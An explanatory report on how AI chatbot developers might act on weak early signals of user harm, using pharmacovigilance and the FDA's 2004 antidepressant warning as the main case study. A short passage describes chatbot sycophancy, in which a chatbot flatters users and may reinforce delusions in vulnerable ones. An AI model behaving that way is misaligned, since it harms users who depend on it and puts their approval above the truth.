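# When AI developers should act on weak early signals of user harm

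## What is a weak early signal of harm, and why is it hard to act on?

AI chatbot developers have received reports that their products worsen delusions, mania or suicidal thinking in some users. A developer may have a few dozen alarming accounts and no study that can show whether the chatbot was the cause, while many other people say the product helps them. Changing the product at once risks taking something useful away from millions of people to prevent a harm it never caused, but more people may get hurt if the developer waits for better evidence. Drug regulators have faced the same choice since the 1960s, and most of the terms for discussing it come from them.

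### Signals, reports and background rates

A signal is information suggesting that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), an international body that writes guidance on drug safety, adopted the wording that American and European regulators now use almost unchanged. CIOMS (2018) defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or something new about a known link, and that "is judged to be of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". The World Health Organization's 2002 definition, which CIOMS reprints, usually requires more than one case report, depending on how serious the event is and how good the information is. Both definitions concern when to start checking. Deciding when to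 warn users or withdraw the product is a separate and harder problem.

A signal is weak when it rests on case reports, small or uncontrolled studies, or stand-in measures, so that chance or another cause could explain it. Researchers observe a stand-in measure in place of the harm itself. CIOMS gives the example of a trial in which a drug disturbs patients' liver enzymes, a possible early sign of liver failure, but no patient has liver failure. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a laboratory test of how often it agrees with a delusional statement.

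Most signals begin with adverse event reports, which are reports that something bad happened to a user of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects such reports on medicines in a large database. It cautions people who search the database that the reports are unverified, that some are duplicates or lack necessary details, and that they cannot be used to work out how often an event occurs. In notes on a predecessor of the database, FDA listed press attention and a product's time on the market among the things that affect whether anyone files a report. A burst of reports after a newspaper story may therefore reflect the publicity rather than an increase in harm. A small number of reports doesn't establish that a product is safe either, since people commonly leave adverse events unreported.

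The other difficulty is the background rate, which is how often a harm occurs in a population without the product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a psychiatric crisis affects 10 in every 100,000 people each year and that a chatbot has 100 million users. About 10,000 of those users will have the crisis this year even if the chatbot has no effect. If the chatbot raises the risk by 10%, about 11,000 will. Forty alarming reports fit either case equally well, because they are about 0.4% of the crises in both. The 1,000 extra crises would matter a great deal, but the reports alone could not reveal them. Knowing that a crisis came soon after a conversation with the chatbot doesn't help much either, because that is true of every crisis among daily users.

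Some harms avoid this problem because they almost never happen on their own. CIOMS suggests that three cases may be enough for a signal when the background rate is close to zero. Regulators also keep lists of events that are rare, serious and usually caused by a drug, such as the sudden loss of a type of white blood cell. The European list excludes conditions that are common in the general population. Suicidal thinking, mania and delusions occur often enough without chatbots that a handful of cases is weaker evidence of harm from a chatbot than three cases of a rare blood disorder are of harm from a drug.

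### Two ways to be wrong

People can suffer when a developer acts against a harm that its product does not cause (a false alarm), or when it acts late or not at all against a harm that the product does cause (delay).

| | The product causes the harm | The product does not cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer acts | Fewer users suffer the harm, though some who were benefiting lose part of the benefit | False alarm: users lose help they relied on, and the real cause of the injuries goes unaddressed |
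| The developer does not act | Delay: the injuries continue, and multiply as more people use the product | Users keep the benefits of the product |

The developer must decide whether to act without knowing whether the harm is real. Even if it is, a warning may also deter people for whom the product was worth the risk. The damage from a false alarm depends on what people turn to when they give up the product. It may be small if they have a safer substitute and large if they are left with no help at all. This issue is central to the long dispute over the FDA's warning about antidepressants and suicide in young people, which some researchers say led to deaths and others call justified and harmless.

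Harm from missing a real signal is also easier to see than harm from a false alarm. When someone is hurt while using a product, their family, doctor or lawyer can connect the injury to it and file a report. Adverse event databases don't include people who never used the product because a warning scared them off. This is a reason to run studies designed to find the harm from false alarms, but not to assume that the harm is large.

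### From report to action

Most drugs reach the market after only a few thousand patients have taken them in trials, according to CIOMS. These trials are fairly short and mainly test whether the drug works. The patients in them also tend to have fewer other illnesses than the people who will eventually take the drug. A harm that affects one user in 20,000 will probably not show up. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, using reporting systems that many countries set up in the 1960s after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects.

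The search for signals starts with reports. US rules require companies to pass on any they receive, while patients and (for most events) doctors report voluntarily. In a guide for its safety staff, FDA (2024) also lists other sources of signals, including medical journals, foreign regulators, citizen petitions and journalists' questions.

Staff then look for patterns. They read incoming reports, generally every week for new drugs in their first three years on the market, and run statistical searches across the whole database. One common search compares the number of reports with the number expected from the rest of the database. If 2% of all reports mention liver failure, a drug with 1,000 reports should have about 20 that do. If it has 60, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 3, and staff examine the drug more closely if the ratio is above a preset threshold. This method is useful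 because it doesn't require a count of users, but any distortion in the reports also affects the ratio, and the FDA treats the results as hypotheses. The agency also lets staff lower the threshold for serious events and reminds them that an unremarkable ratio does not show that a drug is safe.

Assessment comes next, and here the question becomes whether the drug is the cause. For each report, reviewers consider:

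- whether the timing fits;
- whether similar products have caused the same event;
- whether there is a plausible biological mechanism;
- how good the information is;
- whether an illness or another medicine could explain what happened.

The strongest evidence on timing comes from patients who stop taking the drug and later start again. If the event disappears and then returns, a single well-documented case can strongly suggest a causal link or even establish one. Without such evidence, the assessment depends heavily on judgment. Researchers have devised several methods for standardising these assessments, but none has been validated, according to the FDA's guide. A team then compares the reports with other available evidence, such as clinical trials, health records and figures on how many people take the drug.

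After this assessment, a signal is, in CIOMS's terms, verified, refuted or indeterminate. A refuted signal can be reopened if new information appears, and an indeterminate one stays on record as a potential risk. The process takes time even when it goes smoothly. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) usually gives a company two months to supply extra data and then gives its own safety committee 60 days to assess them, so one round of questions takes about four months, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). The committee can shorten this when the danger to public health warrants it.

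The regulator then chooses among responses of increasing strength. The mildest is to keep watching. When the evidence cannot support a causal link, the FDA can mark the event as one "of interest" and continue to monitor it closely. The FDA also publishes a list of open signals each quarter, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, with a caution that a listing does not mean the FDA has found the medicine to be the cause or is advising patients to stop taking it. A regulator that wants more data can demand it, for instance by requiring the manufacturer to run a new study.

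The next step up is a label change, for which US law sets a fairly low bar. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a manufacturer must warn of any clinically significant hazard once "reasonable evidence" links it causally to the drug, without waiting for definite proof. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) lists factors for judging whether evidence is reasonable, including how often people report the event, whether it is more common among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo, and whether it is more common at higher doses.

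A boxed warning (or "black box warning") is the most prominent warning the FDA requires on a drug label. The agency ordinarily reserves it for reactions so serious, relative to the drug's potential benefit, that prescribers must consider them, and for serious reactions that careful use can prevent. A contraindication, which rules the drug out for certain patients, is harder to justify because the hazard must be known rather than theoretical and the risk must clearly outweigh any benefit to those patients. The FDA can also restrict supply so that only specially trained doctors may prescribe the drug or only monitored patients may receive it. The most severe action, which the agency rarely takes, is to suspend the drug or withdraw it from the market. EMA's *Signal management* describes a similar range of options for Europe, from no action to urgent safety restrictions.

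Regulators can respond more strongly to a grave harm than to a mild one on the same evidence. For example, boxed warnings on drugs usually rest on clinical data, but where none exist, serious toxicity in animals can be enough.

### Chatbots, sycophancy and AI psychosis

The chatbots in this report run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what words are likely to come next. A model writes an answer by repeating this prediction many times. Developers train it further to be a useful conversation partner, in part by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

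Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users, even when they are wrong. It arises partly because people often like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy about a restaurant review is a nuisance, but if a user has begun to believe that strangers are sending them coded messages, a chatbot that agrees might strengthen the belief, and the user can talk to it at any hour for as long as they want.

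AI psychosis is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) puts the term in quotation marks in its headline, with good reason, because the term suggests that the AI is the cause, which is still in question. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon writes more cautiously that long engagement with a chatbot may trigger, amplify or reshape delusions in vulnerable people. He adds that published accounts can leave out other explanations, such as lost sleep, drug use or an existing risk of psychosis. Heavy chatbot use may also be a result of mania, since a person entering a manic episode may talk to a chatbot all night.

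Hudon's review covers 71 news articles about 36 cases. In a later Open Forum essay, *AI chatbots and mental health*, he cites an estimate of more than 987 million chatbot users worldwide. These figures can't give a meaningful rate of harm, because journalists choose which cases to cover and nobody knows how many they miss. Hudon acknowledges that there is no reliable estimate of how often such harm occurs or whether it is increasing.

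### Why compare chatbots with drugs?

Drug regulation has a longer written record than most fields of decisions that officials made before the evidence was conclusive. Regulators have collected reports of suspected harm for some sixty years, and they have often had to explain in public what they knew and why they acted. In many cases researchers later found out whether the harm was real, so the decision can be judged in hindsight. Some of the harms also overlap with those suspected of AI, since regulators have had to decide whether a medicine was making patients suicidal when the illness it treated could do the same.

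The comparison with drugs has limits. CIOMS restricted its framework to drugs and similar biological treatments, and excluded even medical devices because the methods for generating and evaluating their safety data differ too much. Chatbots differ from drugs even more than devices do. Every tablet of a medicine contains the same substance, but a chatbot's output depends on what the user types, and its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. By the time someone has studied a suspected harm, the version that prompted the suspicion may no longer be in use.

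Other differences favour the developer. A drug company seldom knows what happened in the hours before a patient fell ill, while a chatbot developer may have the whole conversation on file. The developer can also try a change on a random share of users and compare them with the rest within weeks, which no regulator can do with a medicine already in use. A developer that investigates a weak signal may therefore be able to strengthen or refute it much faster than the FDA could.

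## What did regulators know when they warned about antidepressants and suicide?

The trials behind the FDA's antidepressant warning were not designed to study suicide. According to The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, drug companies ran most of them after a 1997 US law offered six extra months of patent protection for testing existing medicines in children. Each trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo (an inactive pill). Only three of 15 such trials in children with depression showed a statistically significant benefit. According to *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), companies left many of the trials unpublished, probably because the drugs had not worked. Doctors who relied on medical journals therefore saw the more favorable part of the evidence.

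### The first warnings, 2003 to March 2004

The concern began with paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. It is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), a type of antidepressant that also includes fluoxetine (Prozac). *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026) traces the FDA's interest to a BBC documentary of October 2002 about patients who had become suicidal on the drug. The agency's account, by Carol Rados, starts with a May 2003 report on paroxetine trials in children, which suggested that the drug might increase suicidality. The FDA uses "suicidality" to cover both suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but not death by suicide.

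Britain's drug regulator then ruled out paroxetine for patients under 18. Spielmans and colleagues date this decision to May 2003. They say the FDA issued its first advisory a few days later, recommending against paroxetine for depressed children until the agency had seen more data. But in a memo, Thomas Laughren, who led the FDA's psychiatric drugs team, dates that advisory to 19 June (Laughren (2004), in *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting*). If the two were only a few days apart, the British decision came in June.

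The FDA asked the makers of other antidepressants for their data and issued a second advisory on 27 October 2003, saying that preliminary results suggested the same risk. In December the British regulator ruled out four more antidepressants for children. It did not rule out fluoxetine, which it considered the only SSRI with a favourable balance of risk and benefit in childhood depression, according to MDedge.

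The FDA held back because it did not trust the way companies had classified adverse events. Rados reports that one company had recorded a child slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt. Laughren told her that a false alarm might make doctors too reluctant to prescribe the drugs, while a missed signal would leave doctors too comfortable with them. The agency sent the reports to suicide experts at Columbia University and waited several months for the result.

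On 2 February 2004 the FDA's outside advisers endorsed the Columbia project but asked for stronger labels straight away. On 22 March the FDA asked companies to add a warning that doctors should watch patients closely, particularly at the start of treatment and when the dose changed. The new text stated that nobody had established a causal role for the drugs. The advisers reasoned that doctors needed the reminder whether or not the drugs were responsible. That is a good argument for acting on a weak signal when the action imposes little burden, since a depressed teenager who has just started treatment needs watching in either case.

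Some critics thought this was far too slow. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the boxed warning came eight months after an FDA scientist had recommended warning the public. PsychiatryOnline's *SSRI Prescriptions to Youth On Decline Since February* (2004) reported that Andrew Mosholder, an FDA reviewer, had already analysed the events as the companies first classified them, and that the Columbia recoding gave results close to his. Nobody could have known beforehand that the results would be so close, and some advisers said the new analysis made the findings more credible.

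### What the recoding found

The Columbia experts read each report without knowing whether the patient had taken a drug or a placebo. They sorted the events into standard categories, such as suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicidal thoughts, and self-injury with unclear intent. Tarek Hammad, an FDA medical reviewer, then compared the drug and placebo groups. His main outcome combined attempts, preparations, and suicidal thoughts.

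This solved the problem of inconsistent labels, but the experts could only judge events that the companies had submitted. Spielmans and colleagues give the example of Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in depressed adolescents. The original journal article listed five suicidal events among the 93 patients on paroxetine, mostly under the term "emotional lability". The FDA counted eight in its analysis, and independent researchers who got access to the patient records years later counted ten. Nobody knows whether other trials had similar gaps.

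The final analysis covered 24 trials, which lasted 4 to 16 weeks and included more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of patients on antidepressants had a suicidal event, compared with 2% on placebo, and no patient in the trials died by suicide.

If 100 young patients take a placebo, about two will have suicidal thoughts or behaviour serious enough to be recorded in the next few months. If the same 100 take an antidepressant, about four will, so the drug accounts for about two extra cases. A doctor whose patient becomes suicidal on the drug cannot tell whether the drug is to blame, because on these figures half of such patients would have become suicidal anyway. Laughren gave the FDA's advisers a slightly higher estimate of two or three extra cases per 100.

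Published accounts give several different ratios for the same finding. Most of the variation comes from which trials and events the analysts included:

| Trials | Events counted | Ratio, drug to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 trials, without TADS | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour | 1.78 (sometimes printed as 1.71) | 1.14 to 2.77 |
| 24 trials, with TADS | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour | 1.95 | 1.28 to 2.98 |
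| 24 trials, with TADS | The same, plus injuries with unclear intent or too little information | 2.19 | 1.50 to 3.19 |
| SSRI trials in depression only, with TADS | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour | 1.66 | 1.02 to 2.68 |

TADS is the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, a publicly funded trial that the FDA added to the 23 it already had. The three ratios that include it come from Hammad (2004), *Results of the Analysis of Suicidality in Pediatric Trials of Newer Antidepressants*. Spielmans and colleagues report 1.71 for the 23 trials, whereas Psychiatric Times gives 1.78. The 1.71 is probably a misprint, because the estimate for ratios like these should be close to the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 1.78 for 1.14 and 2.77.

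A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and a ratio of 1 means no difference between drug and placebo. All four intervals lie above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although the interval for SSRIs in depression starts barely above 1.

The figures for individual drugs were much less informative. In the depression trials the ratio was 1.37 for citalopram and 8.84 for venlafaxine, but the interval for venlafaxine ran from 1.12 to almost 70. The nefazodone trials had no events. Hammad looked for imbalances between the groups in 17 patient characteristics and found none that could explain the overall result. He also tested 12 features of the trials, but none explained why some trials showed a risk and others didn't.

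### The trial with the clearest signal

The patients in TADS were more like those doctors normally treat than the patients in the manufacturer's three fluoxetine trials, which had screened patients carefully and shown no signal. TADS assigned 439 depressed adolescents to fluoxetine, placebo, cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured talking treatment), or fluoxetine and therapy together. During the first 12 weeks, 10 of the 109 patients on fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event (9.2%), compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo (2.7%). The rate was 4.5% with therapy alone and 4.7% with the combination.

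The difference in suicidal events between fluoxetine and placebo was statistically significant, but it was based on 13 patients who had such events. It would not have been significant if eight of them had been on fluoxetine and five on placebo. The same trial gave the best evidence that fluoxetine works. Laughren told the advisers that, per 100 patients, about 25 more improved on fluoxetine than on placebo, and roughly seven more had a suicidal event.

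A later paper by the TADS team made the risk look smaller by counting events over 36 weeks. That period included a 24-week follow-up in which everyone knew what they were taking and some placebo patients had switched to treatment. The paper reported events in 16 patients (14.7%) in the fluoxetine group and 12 (10.7%) in the placebo group, which was no longer a significant difference. But Spielmans and colleagues show that only three of those 12 were taking a placebo when the event happened. Four had left the trial and were taking medication elsewhere, and five had started medication after the placebo phase.

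Researchers often count patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if their treatment later changes, because this keeps the groups comparable. But this is a poor way to measure a side effect when most of the events in the placebo group happened to people on medication. In a note under a table, the team reported that fluoxetine carried a higher risk than placebo when they counted only events that occurred on the assigned treatment. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) cites a review that found that none of the seven abstracts from TADS publications mentioned the difference in suicidal events.

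### How weak was the signal?

The strength of the evidence depended on the harm, and for suicidality it was fairly strong. The trials randomly assigned depressed teenagers to an antidepressant or a placebo. Some teenagers become suicidal on a placebo too, so researchers subtract the placebo group's rate from the antidepressant group's to estimate the excess due to the drug. Few weak signals of harm come with that kind of comparison.

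David Fassler of the American Psychiatric Association objected that the increase was significant only after the FDA had combined suicidal thoughts with suicidal behaviour, and depression trials with anxiety trials. His point about pooling was fair, though the SSRI depression trials did reach significance by themselves. Khan and colleagues go further and write that the 2004 data showed no statistically significant increase, which is wrong for the pooled results.

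A more awkward finding was that patients on the drugs scored no worse for suicidal thinking, an item on the questionnaires that trial staff used to rate every patient's depression. If the drugs made young people suicidal, one might expect those scores to be worse. Spielmans and colleagues reply that the item is too crude. In the manufacturer's own review of its paroxetine trials, 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo had suicide-related events, yet the questionnaire item showed no difference. That makes the similar scores less reassuring, but it doesn't fully explain them.

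The evidence about death by suicide was weak. Suicidality was a stand-in measure, and the trials were far too small to measure deaths directly. No patients died by suicide, but that rules out very little. If about half of the 4,400 patients took a drug, the true rate among them could still be as high as 3 in 2,200, or about 1 in 730, by a standard statistical rule. The companies had also usually excluded actively suicidal patients, and trial staff saw participants often, so ordinary patients might have been at greater risk.

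Short trials also couldn't show what happened later. At the September 2004 meeting, Norman Fost, one of the advisers, asked whether there would be more suicides or fewer if no child took SSRIs. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, replied that there was "not going to be any way to answer that". He thought a drug might cause suicidality early in treatment and then protect patients by preventing relapse. The FDA had good evidence of an early risk but almost no evidence about the net effect on deaths, and its critics and defenders have argued about that effect ever since.

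### A split vote

Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on 13 and 14 September 2004. They agreed that the data showed an increased risk and that this finding should apply to all nine drugs, because there was not enough evidence to rule out the risk for any of them. They voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. The transcript, FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004), includes each member's reasons.

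Most of the disagreement was about what doctors and parents would do. Robert Nelson voted yes because the handheld databases doctors used displayed a boxed warning first, and doctors would otherwise miss the information. Barbara Wells voted no because she feared that patients who needed the drugs would lose access to them. Daniel Pine worried that family doctors would stop prescribing in places with no child psychiatrist. He had also pointed out that talking therapy did no better than placebo in TADS, so patients who gave up medication might have no good substitute. Matthew Rudorfer weighed the two or three extra cases per 100 against a 15% risk of suicide that he attributed to untreated illness. Michael Fant thought that careful wording would deter careless prescribing without keeping the drugs from children who could benefit.

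Wayne Goodman, the psychiatrist who chaired the meeting, voted for the boxed warning. He expected it to alarm parents, but thought it was worth adding because it would "raise the threshold to prescribing" and force a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. The Associated Press (2004) reported that he had also warned of a possible backlash.

The committees did not vote on a ban. Goodman said a ban would have failed, mostly because of members' experience rather than the data. Laughren had explained that an American contraindication allowed no exceptions, whereas the British version might allow exceptions for specialists. This difference makes the British and American decisions look further apart than they were.

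### What the warning asked doctors to do

On 15 October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on all antidepressants, including many not among the nine in the trials. Some advisers had feared that a warning on SSRIs alone would push doctors towards older antidepressants that were not necessarily safer. The FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* (2004) announced the order and asked families to observe young patients daily.

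The box stated that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidality in children and adolescents, and that anyone considering one for a young patient "must balance this risk with the clinical need". Its main instruction was to monitor patients: "Patients who are started on therapy should be observed closely for clinical worsening" (PsychiatryOnline, *Text of Black-Box Warning*, 2004). It also told doctors to watch for suicidality and unusual changes in behaviour, and to tell families to do the same. The box gave the 4% and 2% figures and noted that no suicides had occurred in the trials.

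At the September meeting Fost had complained that the word "monitoring" meant nothing to him as a doctor. The longer warnings section of the label now specified what it meant: ideally, someone would see the patient or family in person every week for four weeks, every two weeks for the next four, and again at 12 weeks. The same section stated that a causal role "has been established in pediatric patients", as Psychiatric News' *FDA Issues Controversial Black-Box Warning* reported. In March the label had said the opposite, and in August Laughren's memo had still described the data as not "black and white". The recoding made a causal link more convincing, but the label gave readers little idea of how uneven the results had been. Later versions were more careful, and by 2006 the box on bupropion (Wellbutrin) referred to an increased risk "in short-term studies".

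The FDA has since given a more specific reason for the boxed warning. In a reply that Khan and colleagues quote, it said that a doctor who sees new suicidal thoughts soon after treatment starts may conclude that the drug isn't working yet and raise the dose. If the drug is causing the thoughts, a higher dose could make them worse.

Writers give different years for the warning because it reached patients in stages. The FDA ordered the warning in October 2004. It expected relabelled stock in pharmacies from about the beginning of November and printed guides for patients in December. But it let companies sell their existing stock, and new packaging was to take several more months, so the changeover ran into 2005.

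Sources also differ on when the warning was extended to young adults. Spielmans and colleagues date the extension to 2006, the year the FDA presented its advisers with 372 placebo-controlled trials involving nearly 100,000 people. Whitely and colleagues date it to 2007, when the FDA moved to change the labels to cover patients up to the age of 24. *Duty to Warn*, a commentary by Goodman and Storch (2020) on the article by Spielmans and colleagues, reports that the odds of suicidality in the trials were higher on antidepressants than on placebo for people under 25, and lower for older people, especially the oldest. Khan and colleagues object that the increase in young adults was not statistically significant.

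### The chair's later view

Sixteen years after the vote, Goodman still thought that the warning was right. He and his co-author Eric Storch say its essential message was to watch for changes in behaviour when treatment starts or is adjusted. They suspect that antidepressants make some young people agitated or impulsive before they become suicidal, which would give doctors and parents a chance to step in. They also write that the intention "was not to discourage appropriate prescribing", and that for most young patients the benefits greatly outweigh the risks.

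This is hard to reconcile fully with what Goodman said in 2004, when he wanted a higher threshold for prescribing and told the committee that the boxed warning "will discourage use". The two positions are consistent only if the warning mostly deterred prescriptions that doctors should not have written. The advisers hoped for that but had no evidence that it would happen. Goodman and Storch acknowledge studies that linked the warning to fewer prescriptions and more suicidal acts, yet they still agree that prescribers have a duty to warn.

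## Did the antidepressant warning do more harm than good?

Critics of the FDA's boxed warning say more young people have died by suicide because of it. They argue that the warning and the news coverage around it frightened doctors and families, so doctors diagnosed depression less often and prescribed fewer antidepressants. As a result, they say, some young people who would otherwise have been treated attempted suicide, and some died.

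Each link needs its own evidence, because a later one can be false even if the earlier ones are true. For example, prescribing could have fallen a long way without hurting anyone if the patients who stopped getting the drugs were mostly those who didn't need them. The warning may also have prevented some suicides, if doctors followed the warning's advice to watch young patients more closely.

### Did fear keep people from treatment?

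The most thorough case against the warning is *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, a 2024 review by Soumerai, Zhang and colleagues of research on the warning's effects. They describe fear as a possible effect, writing that the warnings "may have the unintended effect of frightening both physicians and youth" (quoted in Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants*, 2024).

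There is little direct evidence that the warning did more harm than good. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues, 2019) describes two patients in Italy. A 24-year-old woman with depression refused an antidepressant because of what she had read online and in the leaflet. A 23-year-old man with panic disorder stopped taking his after a few days, partly because of the boxed warning. Both later attempted suicide, and both recovered once they took the drugs regularly. But the man also doubted that the drug would work, and by the time of his attempt he had become dependent on a tranquilliser and lost his place in his football team. Two case reports are a weak signal that the warning causes harm, just as the first reports about antidepressants were a weak signal that the drugs do.

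The timing of news coverage offers some indirect support. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that changes in SSRI use in Britain and the Netherlands coincided with intense coverage and were larger in children and young adults. In the United States, antidepressant use also fell among adults over 30, whom the warning never covered, so people seem to have been reacting more to general alarm than to a careful reading of the label.

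Khan and colleagues, writing in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, think that doctors avoided diagnosing major depression because they were afraid of lawsuits. In their view, a doctor whose patient died could cite the warning to defend not prescribing, but had no official guidance to cite in defence of prescribing. This is plausible, but their supporting figures are mostly suicide rates, which can't show why a doctor did or didn't make a diagnosis. Prescribing would also have fallen if doctors had simply followed the FDA's advice to weigh the risk against the patient's need.

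### How far did treatment fall?

The main American evidence comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before an event with the level and trend after it. Their data covered about 1.1 million adolescents aged 10 to 17, 1.4 million young adults aged 18 to 29, and 5 million older adults in 11 health plans.

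For each age group, the researchers estimated the trend in antidepressant use from the start of 2000 to September 2003, and again from 2005 to 2010. They left out the five quarters in between, when the FDA was issuing its advisories and the boxed warning. They then extended the first trend forward to project what use would have been without the warnings. The estimated effect is the gap between this projection and actual use.

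This method deals well with slow changes that were already under way, because the projection includes them. A simple before-and-after comparison would count them as part of the warning's effect. But the projection assumes the old trend would have continued, and anything else that changed abruptly at about the same time will look like an effect of the warning.

By the end of 2006, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents, 24% below it among young adults and 14% below it among older adults. Spielmans and Parry (2021), in *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, describe the adolescent gap as less than one percentage point. Both are correct, because the projection implied that about 2.25% of adolescents would be taking an antidepressant in a given quarter, and about 1.55% were.

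In *Response to “Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides”*, Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues (2021) accuse their critics of hiding a large effect by leaving out the relative figure. That is a fair complaint, but the relative figure can mislead too. They report that fewer than 2% of adolescents were taking the drugs just before the warnings. The 31% is also measured against a projection of earlier growth, so part of it is growth that never happened, and that part gets bigger the further the projection runs. By the second warning in 2007, they put the gap between projected and actual use at almost 50%.

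Other studies also found that treatment fell. The Hospitalist reports that the 2024 review found declines of 20% to 40% in doctor visits for depression and 20% to 50% in antidepressant use. In Britain, prescribing to young people dropped by 40% to 50% between 2003 and 2005, but *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that the initial decrease in Germany was slight.

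Researchers disagree about how long the fall in antidepressant use lasted. Lu and colleagues found that adolescent use began to recover after 2008 but was still below its 2004 level in 2010. Kafali and colleagues analysed a national survey and found that use among children aged 5 to 17 fell from about 2.25% to 1.75% and returned to its earlier level by 2009. The fall was temporary in Britain and the Netherlands, where SSRI use doubled over the decade.

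Whether the drop in antidepressant use did harm depends largely on who went without treatment. Spielmans and colleagues rely on two studies to answer this. In Kafali's survey, antidepressant use did not fall among children whose parents rated them as severely impaired. Valluri and colleagues followed about 40,000 young people with a new diagnosis of depression. The share who took antidepressants fell from 42% to 35%, but the fall was not statistically significant among those with major depressive disorder. The share who had psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%. Spielmans and colleagues conclude that doctors responded sensibly, by prescribing less to the patients who needed the drugs least.

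Soumerai and his co-authors reply that neither study can measure a change in trend. Valluri had only three months of data before the first advisory, and Kafali's survey had too few early observations. If treatment of severely impaired children had been rising before the warning, a flat rate afterward could still mean that fewer children were treated than if the rise had continued. Another problem is that Valluri's study included only patients with a diagnosis. If doctors were diagnosing fewer people, the share of diagnosed patients in therapy could rise while the total number in therapy fell. This may explain why Lu and colleagues cite studies that found no compensating increase in psychotherapy.

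Even so, Kafali's finding is the best available evidence on who lost treatment, and it is a problem for the critics. A time series of the whole population can't show which patients lost treatment. Lu and two co-authors even suggest that use may have fallen mostly among people with milder depression.

### Did suicide attempts rise?

Lu and colleagues counted hospital admissions and emergency visits for poisoning by psychotropic drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts, because the health plans recorded the causes of injuries inconsistently. Psychotropic drugs include antidepressants, tranquillisers and other drugs that act on the mind. By late 2006 these poisonings were about 22% above the projection among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. That amounts to roughly 77 extra poisonings in a population of 2.5 million.

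The paper's detailed results are less tidy than its headline figures:

| Group | Change in antidepressant users per 100,000 | Change in poisonings per 100,000 | Relative change in poisonings (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 10–17 | −892 | +0.3 | +2% (−3% to +7%) |
| Boys, 10–17 | −507 | +3.9 | +104% (+27% to +182%) |
| Women, 18–29 | −1,749 | +5.1 | +36% (+29% to +43%) |
| Men, 18–29 | −597 | +3.2 | +34% (+24% to +44%) |
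| Adults, 30–64 | −1,621 | +0.5 | +5% (−7% to +17%) |

If a lack of treatment caused the poisonings, they should generally have increased most in the groups that lost the most treatment. Antidepressant use fell further among adolescent girls than boys, but the whole increase in adolescent poisonings was among boys. The explanation also fits older adults poorly. Their antidepressant use fell more than twice as far as adolescents' in absolute terms, but their poisonings did not rise significantly. Lu and colleagues, who use older adults as a comparison group, say that their use fell less, which is true only in relative terms. They also point to studies showing that adults found other treatments instead, which may explain the adult result but not the result for girls.

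The stand-in measure was controversial from the start. Lu and colleagues called it validated, citing a paper by Patrick and colleagues. Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, who co-wrote that paper, objected in a response to the BMJ with Deborah Azrael, which the blog 1boringoldman reprinted in *its origin…* (2014). They wrote that in US hospital data the measure misses 60% of admissions for deliberate self-harm, and that a third of the cases it captures are not deliberate self-harm. Lu and colleagues had put that share at a fifth, a figure that Spielmans and colleagues trace to Canadian data.

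In their *Authors’ reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche* (2014), Lu, Simon and Soumerai say that they checked the measure in three of their own health systems and found that between 62% and 80% of the adolescent poisonings were deliberate. They also argue that a measure that misses many attempts can still show a change if it misses a similar share each year. They are right, and this answers the complaint about missed cases. The more serious worry is that poisonings that weren't suicide attempts became more common. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist quoted in PsychiatryOnline (2014), pointed to a large rise in accidental poisonings from stimulants and suggested that drug misuse might explain the result. Lu and colleagues answer that poisonings rose abruptly, at a time they had specified in advance, whereas a trend in drug misuse would probably be gradual.

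Barber and her co-authors also looked for the increase in five other sources: a national survey of high school students, two national estimates of hospital treatment for self-harm, a complete count of California hospital admissions, and death records. None showed an increase after the warnings. Lu and colleagues reply that nobody has validated the survey's questions and that one of the hospital series seems to show spikes in 2004 and 2005, though Barber had already noted that this series fluctuates from year to year. The California count is harder to dismiss because it has no sampling error.

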